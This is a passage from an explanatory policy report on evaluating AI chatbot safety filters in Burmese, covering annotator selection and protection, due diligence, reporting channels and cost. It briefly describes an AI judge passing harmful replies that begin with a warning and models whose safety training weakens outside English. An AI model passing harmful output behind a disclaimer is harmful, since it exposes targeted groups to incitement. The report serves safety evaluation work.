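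The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in Kiswahili. Japanese has far more text and software than Kiswahili, so the amount of these a language has is a poor guide to how well an AI judge will do in it. The judge's most common error was accepting a reply because it began with a warning, even though harmful content followed. The test had few annotators for most languages and a single run for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

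A Burmese panel would have to check its own AI judge. Labelling each reply to the 300 harmful test prompts three times would take about 30 more hours at the same 2 minutes per label, and longer replies would take more time.

### Who the testers are

The people who choose the labels affect the result, so a developer should publish a general description of them that doesn't identify anyone. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for this. It covers how researchers selected annotators and what language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest those annotators had. It also covers whether the annotators represent more than a language.

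SEA-SafeguardBench treated its annotators fairly well. Tasawong and colleagues paid people even for a trial round they failed, and let anyone uncomfortable with the material opt out. But they accepted only students who had passed an English test, a requirement that excludes many of the people whom Burmese hate speech targets, especially Rohingya in refugee camps. A panel that judges Burmese prompts can work in Burmese, with an interpreter for the developer.

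Under the 300-hour plan, each person would write 75 harmful prompts and label about 225 written by others. This workload is much smaller than the 1,000 or more items a day that Facebook's former monitors described, but the prompts concern violence that some of the panel may have survived. Rohingya annotators' judgement is most valuable on the material most likely to distress them. Their burden could be reduced by short sessions, paid breaks, counselling, the right to skip a prompt without explanation, and recruiting more than two Rohingya to share the work.

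Human Rights Myanmar assessed the risks of its monitoring and chose not to publish the hateful posts, partly because reprinting them could retraumatise the people they attack. A developer can likewise describe its test prompts by category in a public report and share the full text only with researchers it trusts.

Testers in Myanmar also risk arrest. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists Myanmar's Ministry of Transport and Communications among the observers at Singapore's 2026 exercise, and the later report printed the testers' names. Inviting the ministry and naming the testers may have been reasonable for an exercise about leaking data, but neither would be safe in a test about incitement by the army. Staff of a public university might also not feel free to say what they think in such a test.

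For such a test, the developer should keep names and payment details separate from the labels, let testers use pseudonyms, and avoid leaving prompts on their phones. It should also ask the testers what would endanger them, since they know more about the risks than a foreign company does.

People in exile can speak more freely, though relatives at home may still be at risk. Exiles' knowledge of slang and rumours also goes out of date, a problem Facebook had with reviewers from the diaspora. A panel could combine people who left recently with advisers inside the country who explain new expressions but never handle the test itself. Both will be hard to find. Human Rights Myanmar reports that many organisations closed or changed their priorities after the 2021 coup and that money for monitoring declined. Developers should pay the few remaining groups for their time and share results with each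 other, so that the groups don't repeat the same work for each company.

### Conditions for launch

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies in every industry and give developers a framework for deciding whether to launch. Human Rights Myanmar explains that companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, look for foreseeable risks, reduce them and check whether the measures work. This process is called human rights due diligence, and companies should do more of it in conflict areas because the possible harm is more severe.

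Due diligence for a Burmese chatbot would include asking who could use it to incite violence, whom a mistaken refusal would hurt, and what the army could learn from stored chats. The developer should ask the affected groups these questions before launch, while it can still change the product.

It should also publish the Burmese test results separately, with the number of prompts, the interval, the false positive rate and the level of agreement for each harm.

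Users need a way to report problems in Burmese, including wrongful refusals. People outside the chat need one too, because they may be the first to see a model's output when someone posts it elsewhere. The reports have to reach someone who reads Burmese and has the authority to lower a threshold, switch off a feature or withdraw an update. Facebook rejected most of Human Rights Myanmar's reports, so a form alone achieves little. The developer could commit to a time limit for urgent reports and publish how many it received and acted on.

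Reports won't reveal most of what a filter misses, so the developer also has to check unflagged chats itself. A random sample is inefficient when harm is rare. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages is harmful, a sample of 400 will probably contain none. Reviewers can mostly check messages that scored just below the threshold, plus a smaller random sample to catch harmful messages that the filter confidently rates as safe. The developer should remove names before the review and delete the sample soon afterwards. It should repeat the fixed test whenever the model or filter changes, and have native speakers add new prompts as slang and rumours change.

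### The developers' objections

The most obvious objection is cost. At the $18 an hour that SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators received, the 300 hours would cost $5,400. Even if recruitment, security and management multiplied that by five, the total would be $27,000. Computing need not add much. Tan and colleagues took 16 hours on a specialised chip to adapt Llama Guard 3 for Singapore, and the result did only about as well as their own small classifier, which trains in a minute or so. They also had native speakers write a test set of just 391 cases.

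The objection is stronger for smaller languages. Myanmar has more than 100, and full tests in all of them would cost at least $540,000 at the lower figure, if the developer could find the people. Where it can't, a test with 100 harmful prompts would still distinguish a filter that catches 85 percent from one that catches half. A developer could begin with the languages of groups that face violence, even if few of its customers speak them.

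Developers can also object that strict conditions would keep useful tools from people. People in Myanmar may want a chatbot for translation, schoolwork or medical information, and journalists in exile may need one to process testimony. Waiting for a perfect filter would certainly deprive them of this help in order to prevent a harm that might not happen. Some would turn to another model that has no filter.

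But people may still use a model in Burmese even if its developer doesn't list the language as supported. One of the two models in the network's ten-language test officially supported only English, yet it could respond in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in its brief on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), that models' safety training can weaken outside English. If a model already answers in Burmese, the developer has in effect released it in Burmese and should test it in that language.

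A developer whose filter fails the test could still offer translation and answers to factual questions in Burmese, while withholding tools that write posts in bulk, generate images of real people or publish directly to a social network. It could then add each tool once the filter meets the conditions for that tool.
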